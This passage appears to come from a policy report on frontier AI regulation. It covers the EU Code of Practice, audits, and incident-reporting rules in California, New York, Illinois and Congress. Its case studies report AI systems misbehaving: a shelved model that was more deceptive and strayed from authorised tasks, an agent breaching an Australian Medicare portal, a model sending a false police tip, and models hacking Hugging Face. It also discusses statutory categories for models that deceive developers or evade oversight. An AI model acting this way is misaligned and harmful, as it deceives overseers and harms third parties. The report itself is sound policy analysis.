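The Code also adopts a minor suggestion from the 2023 paper, that AI developers borrow internal audit and similar practices from other industries. One way to comply with this part of the Code is to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret this part and includes a detailed checklist.

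Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticized the rest for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were still not on the list.

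Signatories to the EU code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The American government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Enforcement began in August 2026 with requests for information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. His firm represents such developers, and he describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

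The Office has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies. The evaluation unit would then have between two and seven people per company, which may be enough to read the reports but is hardly enough to repeat the tests.

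### Whether European rules spread

Anderljung told Rodriguez in 2023 that EU rules would "probably" spread abroad. A developer that has spent heavily on one model wants to sell it everywhere, and so has reason to meet the strictest large market's requirements when building it, as carmakers did when California tightened its emissions rules. He expected less spread where a company could comply by making a late change, such as fine-tuning a separate version for Europe.

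By that reasoning, the Code's tests should spread easily outside Europe. A company that checks a model's knowledge of weapons before a European launch can use the results in every other market, and most of the leading American developers have signed the Code. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work fitted the Code. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so nobody knows how much of this work they would have done anyway. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that handled images.

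The Code's chairs and vice-chairs hoped it would be a starting point for global standards, but legislation shows less sign of that. SB 53 requires a safety framework, as the Code does, but it doesn't require outside testing or forbid a developer to go ahead when the risks are unacceptable. The clearest case of one government's frontier rules spreading to another is within the United States, where New York took its definitions from California.

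### Audits in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 restores the audit requirement from SB 1047. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The value of these audits will depend largely on what the auditors examine. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they can find violations of that framework but not weaknesses in it.

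Outside audits have also come up in Congress, in a House draft of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Any such bill raises the question of preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws. AI companies have argued that one national rule would spare them from complying with a different law in each state. Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would replace the state duties with weaker ones. Illinois could keep its audits if a federal law only set a minimum, but a law that barred all state rules on the subject could end the audits before they begin.

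The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, and the California, New York and Illinois laws still stood.

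### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have tied at least one major release to test results without a law setting the required score. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Reuters reported the decision in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Anderljung wanted this link between assessment and deployment, and here it delayed a commercial product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided differently under less pressure to be careful or more pressure to compete.

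Outside evaluators have since begun working inside two of the leading companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

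Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks, the example Anderljung used in 2023. The comparison holds for access, since someone inside the company can see how it makes decisions as well as what its finished models do. But a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can't choose its examiner or withhold documents. Anthropic chose METR and granted the access itself, and OpenAI's evaluators each work within a scope agreed with the company.

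Companies also differ in how much control they have over what evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If METR finds a serious problem, it can tell the public, subject to redactions, but it can't order the company to fix the problem as a bank supervisor could.

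## Reporting to governments and disclosure of incidents

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to find out for themselves what frontier developers were building. In 2023 most public information about AI models came from companies and private groups, and Anderljung's group thought a regulator that relied on it might supervise the wrong companies or write rules that didn't work. They suggested four ways to gain regulatory visibility: voluntary disclosure by companies, mandatory disclosure, audits, and protection for employees who reported dangers. Because information about the strongest models and their security would be worth stealing, they advised governments to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to few people.

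In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung suggested that a part of government invite developers to describe the models they planned to build and release. He also wanted someone to monitor how people used a model after its release, and hoped that watermarks in its output would help social media companies trace the effects.

Anderljung and his co-authors wrote little about incident reporting and didn't list it among their four visibility tools. They suggested that a regulator with enforcement powers could require reports of accidents "above a certain level of severity", and that a licensing regime might require developers to keep a register of safety incidents. They also advised developers to create channels for reporting incidents after release, so that they could update their risk assessments. They didn't propose a reporting deadline or say how severe an accident had to be. Legislators have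 since had to decide both, and the severity test has mattered more than the deadline.

### Advance notice to Washington

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made advance notice compulsory by directing the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model above the compute threshold. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. These requirements were close to what Anderljung had asked for, but the order did not let the government stop a training run.

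Because Congress had passed no AI law that Biden could use, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies about industries that matter for national defence. He could create the reporting duty quickly this way, but the next president could end it just as quickly.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report information, including about their safety tests. The department did not publish what they reported. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025.

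After that, Washington relied on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to keep making voluntary agreements. The review Trump set up in June 2026 is also formally voluntary. Both arrangements focus on models nearly ready for release, whereas Biden's order covered training that hadn't started.

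The EU now has the strongest requirement for advance notice, giving developers two weeks to tell the Commission about a large training run. New York will require large frontier developers to register from January 2027. According to the State Senate's text, they will have to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and need not mention planned models.

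Large developers must send California and New York summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about models that the public hasn't seen. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York.

### What counts as an incident

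| Measure | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (never in force) | An event that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm, such as theft of weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request | 72 hours after learning of it or having good reason to believe it happened | Attorney General | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for later violations, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | No duty to publish reports |
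| SB 53 (California) | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same four incidents | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one happened; the same 24-hour rule | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
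| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish reports |

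Illinois's SB 315 also deals with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The four incidents in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are narrow:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
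- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the most capable model's weights without hurting anyone, the theft would not be a critical safety incident in California, or in New York once its law takes effect. Yet Anderljung and his co-authors gave theft as one of their main reasons for regulating development. SB 1047 listed theft of weights without requiring an injury, and the EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting it.

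New York's shorter deadline was a compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but gave up a requirement to report threats that a company believed were imminent. The shorter deadline is useful, but it applies to very few events.

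Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but neither imposes a fine on developers below the revenue threshold that fail to report.

### The Medicare breach and the false police tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

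The breach was probably not reportable under SB 53, the only one of the American laws then in force. Its effects were minor, far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and losing control of a model counts only if somebody is injured. The deception category would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself, and in a way that pointed to catastrophic risk. The breach would probably not be reportable under New York's definitions either. SB 1047 might have covered it, but only if the breach had demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

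The EU Code fits better, because it includes cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days. OpenAI could still have argued that this breach wasn't serious, and it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers harm outside Europe.

A report to California might not have helped Australia anyway. SB 53 allows state officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. It doesn't mention foreign governments, and it doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into.

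In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case about two months later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). None of the definitions in the table seems to cover a false tip that caused no serious harm. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the compute thresholds.

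A shorter deadline would not have solved the problem in Philadelphia, because under all these rules the deadline runs only from when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to suspect it. Anthropic would have needed to check sooner what its model was doing on other people's websites. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it identifies critical safety incidents, but not how it finds smaller ones.

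Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also didn't cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had earlier opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it. The company asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

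### The House bill on dangerous capabilities

Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the later kill-switch bill, introduced a much broader reporting duty in the House on 25 June 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have seven days to tell the commerce secretary about dangerous behaviour or a dangerous capability, even if it had harmed nobody. Developers would have to report models that try to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, credible attempts to steal model weights, and abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. They would also have to report evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without being prompted to.

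The bill would also require developers to report near misses in which only luck prevented harm. Congressional leaders would be notified within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The commerce secretary would decide which models the bill covers, giving particular weight to their capabilities, and could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

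The Medicare breach would probably have qualified as unauthorised access if the bill had been law and had covered the model. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. It would count if Claude got around a safeguard to send it, but a false statement on a public form is not in itself on the bill's list of incidents.

In return, the bill would exempt the reports from public records laws and bar their use as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer. No government could use them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the bill itself or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. These protections should make companies more candid, particularly about near misses. But Anderljung and his co-authors wanted visibility largely so that regulators could write better rules, and a regulator might struggle to use what it learned from these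 reports for that purpose.

Moran said the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the bill's only sponsor when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Another House bill from that month, summarised in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create a voluntary programme and a national database for reports of AI flaws.

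In July the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopted California's four types of reportable incident, with changes to two of them. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model would have to be reported even if no one was killed or injured. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the deadline would be 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier federal proposal.

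A federal reporting law could also replace the state reports, because California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal rule that is about as strict as their own or stricter. Moran's seven-day deadline would meet California's 15-day standard but might not meet New York's 72-hour one. Only New York would still require a copy of each federal report.

### Who would notice a missing report

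California's portal accepts confidential incident reports from developers and the public, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The state has not yet published any totals, and its first yearly summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, a total of zero would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

In the most prominent compliance dispute so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports this as a possible violation of SB 53. The violation remains an allegation, and only the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

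The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had foreseen this kind of enforcement. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General depends on press reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions. Outsiders can see when a public document is missing, but incident reports are confidential, so the state depends mainly on whistleblowers to learn that a company has failed to send one.

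SB 53 gives whistleblowers strong protection but covers few employees. Those it covers can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

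SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer outside the group can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but may have little protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law, and SB 53 permits a good deal of dangerous conduct. SB 1047 would have covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

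New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law provides much of the missing protection. It protects workers, including former employees and independent contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that covers such dangers.

The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees, so a contractor who finds that a company has hidden a serious incident has clearer protection under the EU's rules than under SB 53. The AI Office also has a channel for confidential tips.
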